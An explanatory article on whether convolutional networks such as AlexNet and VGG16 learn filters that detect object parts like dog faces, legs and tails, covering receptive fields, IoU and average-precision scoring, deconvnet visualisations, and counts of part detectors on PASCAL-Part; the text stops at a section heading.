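# Part detectors in convolutional networks: the search for dog faces, legs and tails in the higher layers

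## What a convolutional network computes, and what would count as a part detector

A convolutional neural network is a program for recognising images. It passes a picture through a stack of layers, each of which applies small pattern detectors to the output of the layer before, and ends with a score for every category in its training set. Training produces these detectors by adjusting millions of numbers a little at a time until the scores agree with the labels on a large collection of photographs.

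Researchers expected these networks to build objects up in stages, with edges in the first layers and recognisable parts, such as a dog's face, legs and tail, in the higher ones. Whether they do depends partly on what counts as a part detector. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) looked for detectors of 105 semantic parts, meaning regions of an object that people have a name for. They found detectors for 34, but a different threshold would have given a different number. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, had already warned that these may be the wrong parts to look for. Eyes, nose and mouth are parts of a face because we have words for them, and a network might recognise faces well by dividing them some other way.

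### One photograph through AlexNet

Much of the early work examined AlexNet, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. An entry that averaged the predictions of several such networks won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The correct label was missing from its top five predictions for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers.

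The input might be a photograph of a dog standing side-on, 227 pixels wide and 227 high, with three numbers (red, green, blue) at each pixel. The original paper gives the input as 224 pixels, but the first layer's arithmetic only works with 227, the figure in the Stanford course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*.

The first layer has 96 filters. A filter (also called a unit or a channel in papers) is one learned pattern detector, and each filter in this layer has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights plus a constant. The network lays the filter over an 11 by 11 patch of the photograph, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products and the constant. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation, a process called convolution.

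A one-dimensional filter from the course notes, with weights 1, 0 and −1, shows why this picks out patterns. On a strip of brightness values 9, 9, 2, where a pale dog meets dark grass, it gives 9 − 2 = 7. On an even patch of fur, 9, 9, 9, it gives 0. On the opposite edge, 2, 9, 9, it gives −7. The rectifier then replaces every negative number with zero, so the filter responds to one kind of edge but not to its mirror image.

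The first-layer filter fits into 55 positions across and 55 down, since (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55. Its responses form a 55 by 55 grid called a feature map, and the layer produces 96 of these maps. All positions in a map share the same weights, so the layer has only 34,944 adjustable numbers. With separate weights at every position, it would need more than 105 million. Sharing weights also makes part detectors plausible, because a filter that responded to tails would respond to them anywhere in the picture.

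The 96 learned filters respond to edges at various angles and spacings, and to blobs of colour. On the dog photograph, one of them might respond strongly along the back and hardly at all elsewhere.

Next comes pooling. The network goes over each feature map with a 3 by 3 window, two steps at a time, and keeps only the largest value in each window. The grid shrinks from 55 by 55 to 27 by 27, and a shift of a few pixels in the dog's outline makes less difference than before. (AlexNet also scales responses down where other filters respond strongly at the same spot. This alters neither the grid nor the region each value depends on.)

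From the second layer on, the filters work on the maps of the layer before rather than on the photograph. The second layer has 256 filters with a 5 by 5 window, which take the pooled maps of the first layer as input, and a second round of pooling cuts the grid to 13 by 13. Layers three, four and five follow without further pooling between them, with 384, 384 and 256 filters and 3 by 3 windows. Each layer-5 filter applies 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 weights to maps from layer 4. One can print a first-layer filter as a small colour picture and see what it matches, but this doesn't work for a layer-5 filter, so one has to find out by experiment what it responds to.

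At layer 5, the network represents the image of the dog as 256 feature maps of 13 by 13 values each. A tail detector in this layer would be a filter whose map peaks at the tail and is low everywhere else, and is low throughout when the dog has no tail. A last round of pooling reduces each map to 6 by 6 values. The final three layers, in which every unit takes input from every value in the previous layer, then turn the maps into 1,000 category scores.

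VGG16, the other network that recurs in this literature, works the same way but with more layers and smaller filters. It has thirteen convolutional layers in five blocks, all with 3 by 3 filters. Papers name a layer by its block and its position in that block, so conv5_3 is the last of the thirteen.

### How much of the picture one response depends on

The receptive field of a value in a feature map is the region of the input image that can affect it. Receptive fields grow with depth even when each layer's convolution window is small. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives a simple example. When one 2 by 2 convolution is stacked on another, each output of the second depends on four values from the first and, through them, on nine pixels of the image.

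*Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) gives the general rule. The field starts at one pixel, and each layer with a window of width k adds (k − 1) times the distance, in image pixels, between neighbouring positions in its input. That distance is the product of the strides (step sizes) of all earlier layers. For AlexNet, the calculation is as follows.

| Operation | Window | Stride | Sum | Receptive field (pixels) | Grid |
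|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 | 4 | 1 + 10 × 1 | 11 | 55 × 55 |
| Pooling 1 | 3 | 2 | 11 + 2 × 4 | 19 | 27 × 27 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 1 | 19 + 4 × 8 | 51 | 27 × 27 |
| Pooling 2 | 3 | 2 | 51 + 2 × 8 | 67 | 13 × 13 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 67 + 2 × 16 | 99 | 13 × 13 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 99 + 2 × 16 | 131 | 13 × 13 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 131 + 2 × 16 | 163 | 13 × 13 |

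The final pooling adds 32 pixels and brings the receptive field to 195, the figure Zhou and colleagues report. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) gives 151 pixels for layer 5, but that figure matches a calculation with 2 by 2 pooling windows, and AlexNet's are 3 by 3. For VGG16, the same paper gives 196 pixels at conv5_3.

A receptive field of 163 by 163 pixels covers about half the area of the photograph. Only the middle 25 of the 169 positions in a layer-5 map have a field that lies wholly inside the photograph.

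These are upper limits, and most of the field has little effect on a filter's response. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve, so the effective field is a fraction of the theoretical one. Zhou and colleagues measured the effective field directly by covering an 11 by 11 patch of an image, recording how much a filter's response changed, and repeating this at about 5,000 positions per image. After the last pooling layer in the ImageNet-trained network, the effective field averaged about 70 pixels on a side, compared with the theoretical 195.

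### Scoring a filter as a detector

To judge whether a filter detects the tail, we need to measure how well the region it picks out matches the region the tail occupies. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1, and regions that do not overlap score 0.

Suppose the dog's tail fills an upright box 20 pixels wide and 80 high, and a layer-5 filter peaks right on it. The tail lies wholly inside the filter's receptive field, so the two share 20 × 80 = 1,600 pixels and together cover the area of the field, 163 × 163 = 26,569 pixels. The IoU is 1,600/26,569, or about 0.06. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues require at least 0.4. To reach that, a part inside the field would have to measure about 103 by 103 pixels, about a fifth of the photograph's area. With a measured field of 70 by 70 pixels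 instead, the best possible IoU is still only about 0.27, because the tail now sticks out at the ends. So even if a filter responded to every tail and nothing else, its raw receptive field would fail as an outline of the tail.

IoU is used to decide whether a single detection is correct, and average precision (AP) scores a detector over a whole set of images. To compute AP, all the detections are ranked by strength of response. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all real instances found so far. AP is precision averaged over the levels of recall. If the test images contain three tails and the ranked detections are a hit, a false alarm, another hit and another false alarm, precision is 1 at the first hit and 2/3 at the second. The tail that the filter missed counts as 0, so the average is 0.56, reported in papers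 as 56 on a scale of 100.

On that scale, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues reached an AP of 70.0 for whole dogs with a system built on AlexNet, described in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013). An older method that models an object as a set of movable parts reached 17.8.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues turned each filter into a detector by treating every local peak in its feature map as a detection, however low. Because receptive fields fit parts badly, they added a linear correction for each pairing of a filter with a part, which predicts a better box from the peak's position and the nine responses around it. Averaged over all parts, the best single filter in layer 5 scored 6.1 without the correction and 19.0 with it.

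The correction seems fair, but it accounts for some of the detection performance. With it, a first-layer filter with an 11-pixel field reaches an AP of 48.7 for horse torsos, even though it detects edges, not torsos. Without it, such filters score zero. This is probably because the test images were crops around single horses, so a large box near the middle lands on the torso more often than not. The best layer-5 filter gets 65.2 on the same part, and its 16.5-point lead over the edge filter is a better measure of what layer 5 contributes than its score alone.

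The standard a filter must meet to be called a "detector" also differs from paper to paper. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) matches filters to regions marked out pixel by pixel, and drops a match only if its IoU is below 0.04. The two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

All of this scoring needs pictures with the parts marked, which ImageNet does not provide. It holds over 15 million photographs in roughly 22,000 categories, and AlexNet was trained on a contest subset of 1.2 million in 1,000 categories, but the contest labels name only the main object. PASCAL-Part adds pixel outlines of object parts to an existing collection, PASCAL VOC 2010. After dropping very small and very rare parts, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had 105 parts from 16 kinds of object. CUB-200-2011 contains photographs of 200 bird species with marked points on the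 body, such as the beak and the tail. A point has no area, so studies on the birds cannot compute an IoU from the points alone and often measure distances instead.

### Three claims about parts

The statement that a network "has learned" dog tails can stand for any of these claims:

1. One filter stands for one part and fires only on it.
2. A small set of filters jointly detects the part.
3. An added classifier can read information about the part out of the layer.

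People usually have the single-filter claim in mind, which requires one filter to respond to most tails and to little else. Girshick and colleagues ran individual filters over about ten million image regions and looked at the regions with the strongest responses. One filter responded to dog faces and also to arrays of dots, so it may find dog faces well enough, but it does not represent them specifically. The strongest responses can reveal that a filter also responds to other things, but not how many dog faces it missed.

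The filter-set claim requires only that several filters together cover the part. One might respond to raised tails, for example, and another to hanging ones. In tests by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, a single layer-5 filter detected people's heads with an AP of 58.2, and adding others did not improve the score. For horse legs, the best single filter scored 23.4, and a chosen set of 14 scored 33.0. Their count of 34 parts includes any part that a single filter or a set detected with an AP above 30, so horse legs qualify only because sets are allowed. The count is therefore evidence for the filter-set claim.

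The read-out claim is much weaker. It holds if a weighted sum of all 256 responses at a position can separate tail from not-tail, after the weights are trained on images with marked tails. The sum can do this even when no single filter or small set of filters carries much information about tails, as long as many filters each carry a little. This added classifier was also trained on part labels that the network never had, so any success is partly due to the classifier.

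If the single-filter claim holds, so do the other two, because one filter is a set of one and an added classifier can put all its weight on that filter. But neither of the other claims implies the single-filter claim. A successful read-out of tails is no evidence of a tail filter, and a layer may still carry information about tails even if no tail filter is found.

None of the three claims, even where true, shows that the network uses the part in its decision. A filter could peak on every tail while the later layers give its map almost no weight in the score for "dog". To test whether the network uses the filter, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by setting the filter's output to zero and checking whether the score drops. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports that a few units play important roles in classification, but we cannot tell from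 a filter's score as a detector whether it is one of them.

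## The expectation of part detectors and the first pictures that seemed to show them

The best-known statement of the expectation is in a *Nature* review of deep learning by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015). They wrote that the first layer typically detects edges and the second typically detects motifs, which are particular arrangements of edges. They were more cautious about parts, writing that the third layer "may assemble" motifs into parts of familiar objects, and that later layers would then detect objects as combinations of those parts.

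Further on, LeCun and colleagues give their reason, without the earlier caution. They argue that images are hierarchies in which edges form motifs, motifs form parts and parts form objects, and that deep networks exploit this. But the fact that a dog has a head, four legs and a tail doesn't mean that a network trained to name the dog will devote filters to them. LeCun and colleagues cite no measurement of parts in either passage.

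The idea is also decades older than AlexNet. Its layered build-up came from research on the visual cortex, and its use of parts came from earlier programs for recognising objects.

### Simple cells, complex cells and the neocognitron

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from single brain cells of anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of light on a screen. They classed 233 of the 303 cells as "simple". In the receptive field of a simple cell, regions where light raises the firing rate lie beside regions where light suppresses it, with straight borders between them. The cell therefore responds best to a slit or an edge that lines up with those borders. Turning a slit by more than 5 or 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. A convolutional filter with weights 1, 0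 and −1 is a crude version of a simple cell.

They called the other 70 cells "complex". These also responded only to a particular orientation, but the exact position of the stimulus mattered much less. One cell responded to a horizontal slit almost anywhere in a field 3 degrees across. It responded when the light came on in the lower half of the field and when it went off in the upper half. Max pooling similarly makes a network less sensitive to exact position. According to LeCun and colleagues, simple and complex cells directly inspired the convolutional and pooling layers.

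These recordings support only the bottom of the hierarchy. The complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel tabulated responded to slits, edges and dark bars, which are much simpler than a dog's leg. For the upper layers, LeCun and colleagues cite a later comparison between networks and monkeys looking at the same pictures. The network's high-level units explained half of the variance in random sets of 160 neurons from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. The overall resemblance is considerable, but it could hold whether or not either system has part detectors.

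In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) described a working program that alternates two kinds of unit modelled on cells in the cat's visual system. S-cells respond to local features, and C-cells tolerate small shifts in those features. Each pair of layers combines the features of the pair below over a larger area. The network learned "without a teacher", by being shown a set of unlabelled patterns repeatedly.

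After training, each pattern activated only one C-cell in the last layer, and that cell responded to no other pattern. Moving the pattern or slightly changing its shape or size did not affect the response. This is a very pure form of the single-filter claim, but it concerns whole patterns. The result did not require cells in lower layers to match parts that a person would name.

LeCun and colleagues trace convolutional networks back to the neocognitron, which they say lacked an end-to-end training method such as backpropagation. Backpropagation starts from the error in the final scores and works out how much each weight in every layer contributed to it. AlexNet learned this way. Its training objective rewards correct category names and has no term for detecting parts in the middle layers, so any part detectors that form there do so because they help the network name the category.

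### Programs with the parts written in

Meanwhile, other researchers had been building parts into their programs explicitly. In 1973, Fischler and Elschlager proposed representing an object as a few templates together with their relative positions. To find a face, such a program matches templates for the eyes, nose and mouth separately, then checks whether the matches are arranged like a face. Fergus, Perona and Zisserman published a model in this tradition in 2003, and Fergus and Zisserman each later co-wrote an early paper on the inner workings of ImageNet networks.

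By the time of AlexNet, the established part-based method was the deformable part model, which Felzenszwalb, McAllester and Ramanan introduced in 2008. It has one template for the whole object and several for its parts. Each part has a usual place but can move, and the score for a position is the sum of all the matches minus penalties for displaced parts. A dog with its head lowered loses a few points for the displacement but still gets credit for having a head. This is the older method that did much worse on dogs than the AlexNet-based system in Girshick and colleagues' comparison. The parts had no names, because the training data marked only whole objects and the part templates were placed automatically during training.

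A deformable part model has explicit parts that can be inspected directly. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, noted that deep networks have no explicit mechanism for matching a part in one image with the same part in another, but thought it an "intriguing possibility" that they did so implicitly. So when the networks began to outperform part-based programs, it was natural to wonder whether they had learned parts without having them built in.

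### Parts learned from one kind of object

Pictures of learned parts from a different type of network already existed by then. In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009) trained a layered network without category labels. Training adjusts the weights so that the network, treated as a statistical model of images, gives a high probability to the training photographs. The network learns one layer at a time. Once a layer is trained, its weights stay fixed and its outputs become the data for the next layer. A further term in the training keeps most units switched off for any given image. Without it, the first layer did not learn edges.

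When the network was trained on photographs of natural scenes, the 24 filters in its first layer became edge detectors, and many of the 100 filters in its second layer responded to contours, corners, angles and the boundaries of surfaces. Neither layer had learned object parts. Lee and colleagues then kept the first layer and trained two new layers on up to 100 photographs from a single category of Caltech-101, a collection sorted by type of object. The new second layer, with 40 filters, learned what they describe as object parts, and the 24 filters of the third layer combined these into larger pieces. The researchers printed the filters for faces, cars, elephants and chairs, and reported similar results for most other categories.

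The network's settings differed somewhat between the two experiments, but the choice of photographs is the most likely reason one second layer learned corners and the other learned parts. Eyes and noses recur throughout a collection of faces, so filters for them help a model account for the images. In the photographs used to train a network on a thousand categories, no small set of shapes recurs as often.

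Lee and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of unlabelled images of cars, faces, motorbikes and aeroplanes. Some second-layer filters seemed to fit parts of one category, and others parts that several categories share. The third-layer filters were more specific to particular objects.

The evidence that these were parts consists of pictures of the weights. To draw a second-layer filter, the researchers added up the first-layer filters, weighted as the second-layer filter weights them, and the result looks like an eye or a wheel. They also measured how well each filter told faces, motorbikes and cars apart, but not whether it detected a part. Their measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision. In the network trained on faces, the average rose from 0.39 in the first layer to 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third. The figures for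 motorbikes were 0.44, 0.69 and 0.81, and for cars 0.43, 0.72 and 0.87.

Higher layers were thus more specific to a category. A nose detector would score well on this test, but so would a filter for whole faces or for the backgrounds common in face photographs. The test on the mixed network has the same limitation. It measured how uncertain the category remained once a filter was strongly active, and this uncertainty was lower in the higher layers. Nobody had marked the noses or the wheels, so there was no way to check how many of them the filters found.

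Another of their experiments came closer to showing that the network detected parts. They blacked out the left half of a face, and the second layer hardly responded on that side. They then let the third layer, which had detected a face from the visible half, send signals back down. After 20 rounds, the second layer's responses had filled in the missing side, so the third layer must have carried some information about which pieces belong where. But the published faces are selected examples, with no error rate. AlexNet also cannot fill in a missing half this way, because it only passes signals upwards.

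### Tracing one response back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus produced the pictures that did most to confirm the expectation for networks trained to classify. They trained a modified AlexNet on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs for about twelve days. Because one cannot print a layer-5 filter as a picture, they started from a single strong response and ran the network backwards to the pixels. The backward network, which they called a deconvolutional network or deconvnet, reuses the weights of the network under study and is not trained separately.

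The procedure runs as follows.

1. Pass a photograph through the network as usual. At every pooling step, record which position in each window held the largest value. These records are called switches.
2. Choose one value in one feature map, and set every other value in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool: enlarge the map again by putting each value back at the position its switch recorded, with zeros everywhere else.
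4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero.
5. Filter: send each value back to the positions it came from, multiplied by the same weights that the filter applied on the way up. In practice this is a convolution with the filter flipped vertically and horizontally.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, down to the image.

The one-dimensional filter with weights 1, 0 and −1 can illustrate the arithmetic. A strip of four brightness values, 9, 9, 9, 2, represents pale fur meeting dark grass at the right-hand end. The filter fits in two positions and gives 9 − 9 = 0 and 9 − 2 = 7. Pooling keeps the 7, and the switch records that it came from the second position. On the way back, unpooling restores 0, 7, and rectifying changes nothing. Filtering multiplies 7 by the three weights and places the result over the last three pixels, which gives 0, 7, 0, −7, an edge that is light on the left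 and dark on the right. The even fur does not appear, although it was as bright as anything in the strip, because it contributed nothing to the response.

In a deep layer, the switches determine much of the reconstruction. They come from one photograph, so the result resembles a small piece of that photograph, with the structures that drove the response emphasized. The reconstruction shows why the filter responded to that photograph, but not what it responds to in general. Zeiler and Fergus therefore showed reconstructions of each filter's nine strongest responses over the ImageNet validation images, next to the original image patches. They did this for a random subset of the filters in layers 2 to 5, so they did not choose filters for how their reconstructions looked.

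The displays fit the expected hierarchy well. The researchers saw corners and combinations of edges with colours in layer 2, and textures, such as mesh, and printed text in layer 3. Layer 4 was more specific to categories. One filter's nine responses were all to dog faces, with the eyes and noses standing out, and another filter responded to birds' legs. In layer 5 the researchers saw whole objects in varied poses, including keyboards and dogs.

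One layer-5 filter shows why the reconstructions are useful. Its nine patches appeared to have little in common, since each had a different object in the foreground. The reconstructions showed only the grass behind the objects. If all nine photographs had happened to show dogs on lawns, someone who saw only the patches might well have called the filter a dog detector.

Zeiler and Fergus found further support for a build-up in stages when they trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer in turn and tested it on Caltech-101. Accuracy rose from 44.8% with layer 1 to 76.6% with layer 4 and 86.2% with layer 5. Like the measurements by Lee and colleagues, these results concern categories rather than parts. The stages also cannot be tied very firmly to particular layers. When Zeiler and Fergus removed layers 3 and 4 from a copy of AlexNet and trained it afresh, the share of images with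 the correct label missing from the top five rose only from 18.1% to 22.1%. Either the remaining layers learned to detect dog faces and birds' legs, or the network could classify images fairly well without detecting them.

### Covering parts of the image

A picture of what excites a filter is not evidence that the network uses the filter. Zeiler and Fergus began to test whether it does by sliding a grey square over a photograph. For each position of the square, they recorded the classifier's output and the activity of the layer-5 filter that had responded most strongly, and they published three examples.

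In the first photograph, a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest filter responded to the dog's face. Covering the face reduced both that filter's activity and the probability of "pomeranian", and if the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. In the second photograph, the strongest filter responded to text on a car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In the third, the strongest filter responded to faces, but the category score depended on the dog. Even the most active filter in the layer may therefore contribute little to the classification, though three photographs are too few to tell how often this happens.

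Their other masking test directly examined whether a network matches the same part across images. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the left eye in each, then the right eye, then the nose, and, for comparison, random regions of the dog. For each photograph, they subtracted the layer's values with the mask from its values without it and kept only the sign of each difference. Then they counted how many signs differed between each pair of photographs.

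Suppose that covering the left eye lowers filters A and B and raises filter C in one photograph, and that in another it lowers A but raises B and C. The direction of change differs for one filter in three, so the score is 0.33. A low score means that hiding an eye changes the layer in much the same way from dog to dog.

| Region covered | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
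| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random region | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, the eyes are clearly more consistent than random regions. The nose is also more consistent on average, but its error margin overlaps with that of the random regions. At layer 7, which is fully connected, the difference nearly vanishes. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that this may be because the upper layers distinguish breeds. For layer 5, they conclude only that the network establishes "some degree of correspondence" between parts.

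Even this may be slightly generous, because some of the agreement could come from the mask's position rather than from what it covered. The layer-5 values keep their places in the grid, and the left eye probably falls in roughly the same place in all five frontal portraits, while a random region need not. The test also can't show whether there is an eye filter, because it adds up changes over the whole layer, and the consistent change could come from one filter or from hundreds. It does give some support to the read-out claim, since a layer that changes predictably when an eye is covered probably carries information about eyes.

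### Gradient images

At almost the same time, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made pictures more directly. Training computes how the error would change with each weight. They kept the weights fixed and computed the gradient of a category's score with respect to the image, which is how the score would change with each pixel.

They used it in two ways. First, they generated images by starting from a blank image and repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that raised the score S(I) for a category such as a breed of dog, with a penalty to keep the pixel values small. This maximises S(I) − λ‖I‖², where ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting images show several aspects of a category's appearance at once. Second, they took a real photograph and marked each pixel by the size of its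 gradient, using the largest of the three colour values. The result, called a saliency map, is brightest where a small change to the pixel would alter the score most.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet performs nearly the same calculation as the gradient method. Both send a signal backwards through the same flipped filters and the same switches, and they differ only at the rectifier. The gradient method blocks the signal wherever the rectifier's input was negative on the forward pass, while the deconvnet instead blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative. The gradient method can make pictures for any unit in any layer, including the category scores, which the deconvnet was not designed to visualize.

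These pictures are weaker evidence for part detectors than they look, because each was made for a whole category. A dog's face in an image made for "dog" may come from one filter or from many. The saliency maps do suggest that some regions of an object affect the class score more than others. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to use the maps to locate whole objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest, but worried that a map might capture only the most distinctive part of an object, so they extended the marked region to the rest of the object by matching colours.

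With that addition, their method located objects with an error of 46.4%, though nobody had trained the network on object positions or built parts into it. This was slightly better than their entry from the year before, which used a part-based model trained with object positions and had an error of 50.0% on the same data. The two systems differed in many other ways, so the comparison is imperfect. The contest winner's error was 29.9%.

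### What the nine strongest responses leave out

The filter displays were the most persuasive of these pictures and the easiest to read too much into. The validation set has 50,000 images and a layer-5 map has 13 by 13 positions, so a single filter produces nearly 8.5 million values over the set, of which the display shows nine. A filter whose nine strongest responses are all to dog faces might respond half as strongly to wheels, flowers or teddy bears. Most of the false alarms would be among these weaker responses, which still matter to the network because the next layer takes in every positive value, not only the largest.

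Missed instances are even harder to notice. The validation set has an average of 50 photographs per category, so a filter that responded only to the faces of one breed, photographed from the front, could fill its nine places several times over, and the display would look just like that of a filter for dog faces in general. The deconvnet can show that a response came from the grass and not from the dog, but it can't reveal a dog face that the filter missed, because it needs a response to start from.

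Two filters whose displays both show nine dog faces can have very different average precision (AP). Suppose a set of photographs contains 100 dog faces. One filter responds to all 100 more strongly than to anything else, so its AP is 100. Another responds most strongly to nine of the faces, then to carpets and car wheels, and never to the other 91 faces, so its AP is 9. To tell the two filters apart, one needs photographs in which somebody has marked every dog face.

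## Counting part detectors against labelled images

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used labelled photographs from PASCAL-Part to count the object parts that AlexNet's filters detect. They also had people name what each filter responds to, and tested which filters the network needs to recognise an object. Their count of 34 parts out of 105 depends on several choices, most of which they deliberately made in the network's favour.

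### A test that favours the network

The network was AlexNet, trained first to classify ImageNet photographs and then to detect the 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC. Neither round of training used part labels. In the second round, boxes marked the objects, so every horse reached the network at roughly the same size and position, which should make its legs easier to learn.

The test images were easy too. The network received only crops of the right kind of object, so a filter tested as a cow-head detector could not raise false alarms on fences or people. The crops also came from photographs the network had trained on.

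As before, every local peak in a feature map counts as a detection. A linear correction, or regressor, replaces the peak's receptive field with a better box, which must reach an IoU of 0.4 with a marked part. If several boxes cover nearly the same region, only the strongest is kept.

The regressor takes eleven inputs, two for the peak's position and nine for the responses around it. Four weighted sums of these inputs give the new box's sideways shift, vertical shift, width and height. To find the weights w for each sum, the researchers paired a peak with a marked part whenever the centre of the peak's receptive field lay inside the part's box. They then minimised Σ aₖ(tₖ − w·γₖ)², where γₖ holds the eleven inputs for peak k, tₖ is the correct value and aₖ is the height of the peak, so that strong peaks count for more. Layer 5 alone needs 256 × 105 = 26,880 regressors, one for each pair of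 filter and part. Without the regressors, single filters detect only large parts, such as the torsos of birds.

One filter may find only some of the forms that a part takes, so the researchers also looked for sets of filters whose pooled detections give the highest AP. Layer 5 has 2²⁵⁶ possible sets, too many to try, so they used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. It starts with 200 random sets of about five filters each. In each of 100 rounds, it computes the AP of every set, combines pairs of sets into new ones, choosing those with higher AP more often, and adds or drops filters at random.

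Averaged over all parts, the sets from layer 5 reached an AP of 24.2. The same number of filters, chosen by their individual scores, reached only 18.8, slightly less than the 19.0 of the single best filter, because the top few filters often find the same instances while each adds its own false alarms. All 256 filters together scored 9.2. Ten runs of the search for car wheels gave almost exactly the same AP, about 39.4. The researchers appear to have chosen and scored the sets on the same photographs, so some of the gain might not carry over to new ones.

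### Heads, legs and tails

The published results include rows for cats, cows and horses but none for dogs. These are the AP scores of the best set of filters in each layer for a few parts.

| Part | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat head | 16.8 | 21.2 | 36.6 | 45.6 | 59.1 |
| Cat ear | 2.5 | 4.7 | 10.6 | 15.8 | 20.3 |
| Cat eye | 0.6 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
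| Cat tail | 1.0 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Horse leg | 6.5 | 14.3 | 21.7 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| Horse torso | 49.6 | 56.8 | 63.8 | 67.4 | 72.3 |
| Average of 105 parts | 9.6 | 14.4 | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |

Layer 5 detects animals' heads fairly well, their legs just well enough to count, and their tails hardly at all. Dogs seem to follow the same pattern. The best set of filters for dog heads finds up to about 80% of them. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues describe dog tails as one of the harder parts to fit a box to, because their size and shape vary so much.

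On average, the scores rise with every layer, as expected if the network builds up parts in stages. Cat eyes are an exception and score best in layer 2. An eye in a photograph is often little more than a dark disc, which an early filter can match. Perhaps the later layers respond to the face around it instead.

The researchers call an AP of 30 a generous threshold for counting a part as found. Some parts would pass it without layer 5. Single first-layer filters, once given a regressor, reach 73.0 for bottle bodies and 43.1 for cow torsos, and also score well on horse torsos. The count of 34 is not adjusted for this, so it is probably too high as a count of parts for which layer 5 has learned something special.

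However, the test only pools the filters' separate detections, so it cannot detect a part that requires a weighted mixture of filters. It therefore does not settle the read-out claim.

The count is also much higher if false alarms are ignored. For 71 of the 105 parts, some set of filters finds more than half of the instances. At least 37 of those parts fail the AP test, so the filters that find them must also fire often on other things, or fire more strongly on other things than on the part. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that these filters are weak part detectors, which fire on the part but not exclusively on it.

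Other networks gave broadly similar averages. An AlexNet trained only on ImageNet scored 23.2 in layer 5, so most of the part detection did not depend on the later training with object boxes. An AlexNet trained to classify scenes, such as kitchens and beaches, scored 18.1. VGG16, a deeper network, scored 22.1 without the training on boxes and 26.1 with it, so its depth gave it an advantage over AlexNet only after that training.

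### What people see in the same filters

PASCAL-Part leaves out many parts, such as the door handles of cars, so a filter might detect a part that the count misses. To check for this, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had two experts divide up the 4,096 pairings of the 256 layer-5 filters with the 16 kinds of object. For each pairing, an expert looked at the ten crops of the object with the strongest responses. If the highlighted regions covered the same thing in at least seven crops, the expert named it and marked it as a part, as background or as something else. For the pairings that both experts judged, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

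For the average kind of object, 7% of the filters, or 18, responded to a part. Another 3% responded to background, such as grass or road, and 10% to something else, usually a colour or a texture but sometimes a piece of a part or several parts together. The annotators found no consistent concept for 78% of the filters.

The annotators judged each filter separately on each kind of object, so these percentages do not mean that 78% of the filters are meaningless. A filter for dog faces has little to respond to in pictures of cars, and its ten strongest responses there may well be a jumble. An average of 18 part filters for each of 16 kinds of object makes about 290 pairings, more than the number of filters in the layer. Many filters could therefore respond to a part of some object, even though few do so for any particular object.

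By this method, 59 of the 105 marked parts had a matching filter, compared with 34 by AP. Both tests used the same network and layer, so the gap gives some idea of how much the count rises when filters are judged by their strongest responses, as Zeiler and Fergus did with their pictures. Some of the gap may also come from the boxes, since the annotators did not require a close fit. The annotators also named more than two dozen parts that PASCAL-Part does not mark, including the hubs and spokes of bicycle wheels, the necks of bottles and the foreheads of dogs.

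The two methods agree better than you would expect from those totals. The annotators also found 24 of the 34 parts with a high AP. Most of the other ten were either animal torsos, for which the annotators preferred narrower names such as "belly" and "back", or labels such as the left side of a bus, which describe a view of the object more than a part of it.

One filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, to legs in pictures of cows and to paws in pictures of cats. Because the annotators considered one kind of object at a time, they could count this filter as a part detector in all three cases, though no single part accounts for all its responses. The researchers suggest that it may respond to a more abstract pattern that people do not notice. Wheels, legs and paws are all where an object meets the ground, which might be what they have in common.

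### Which filters and parts the network needs

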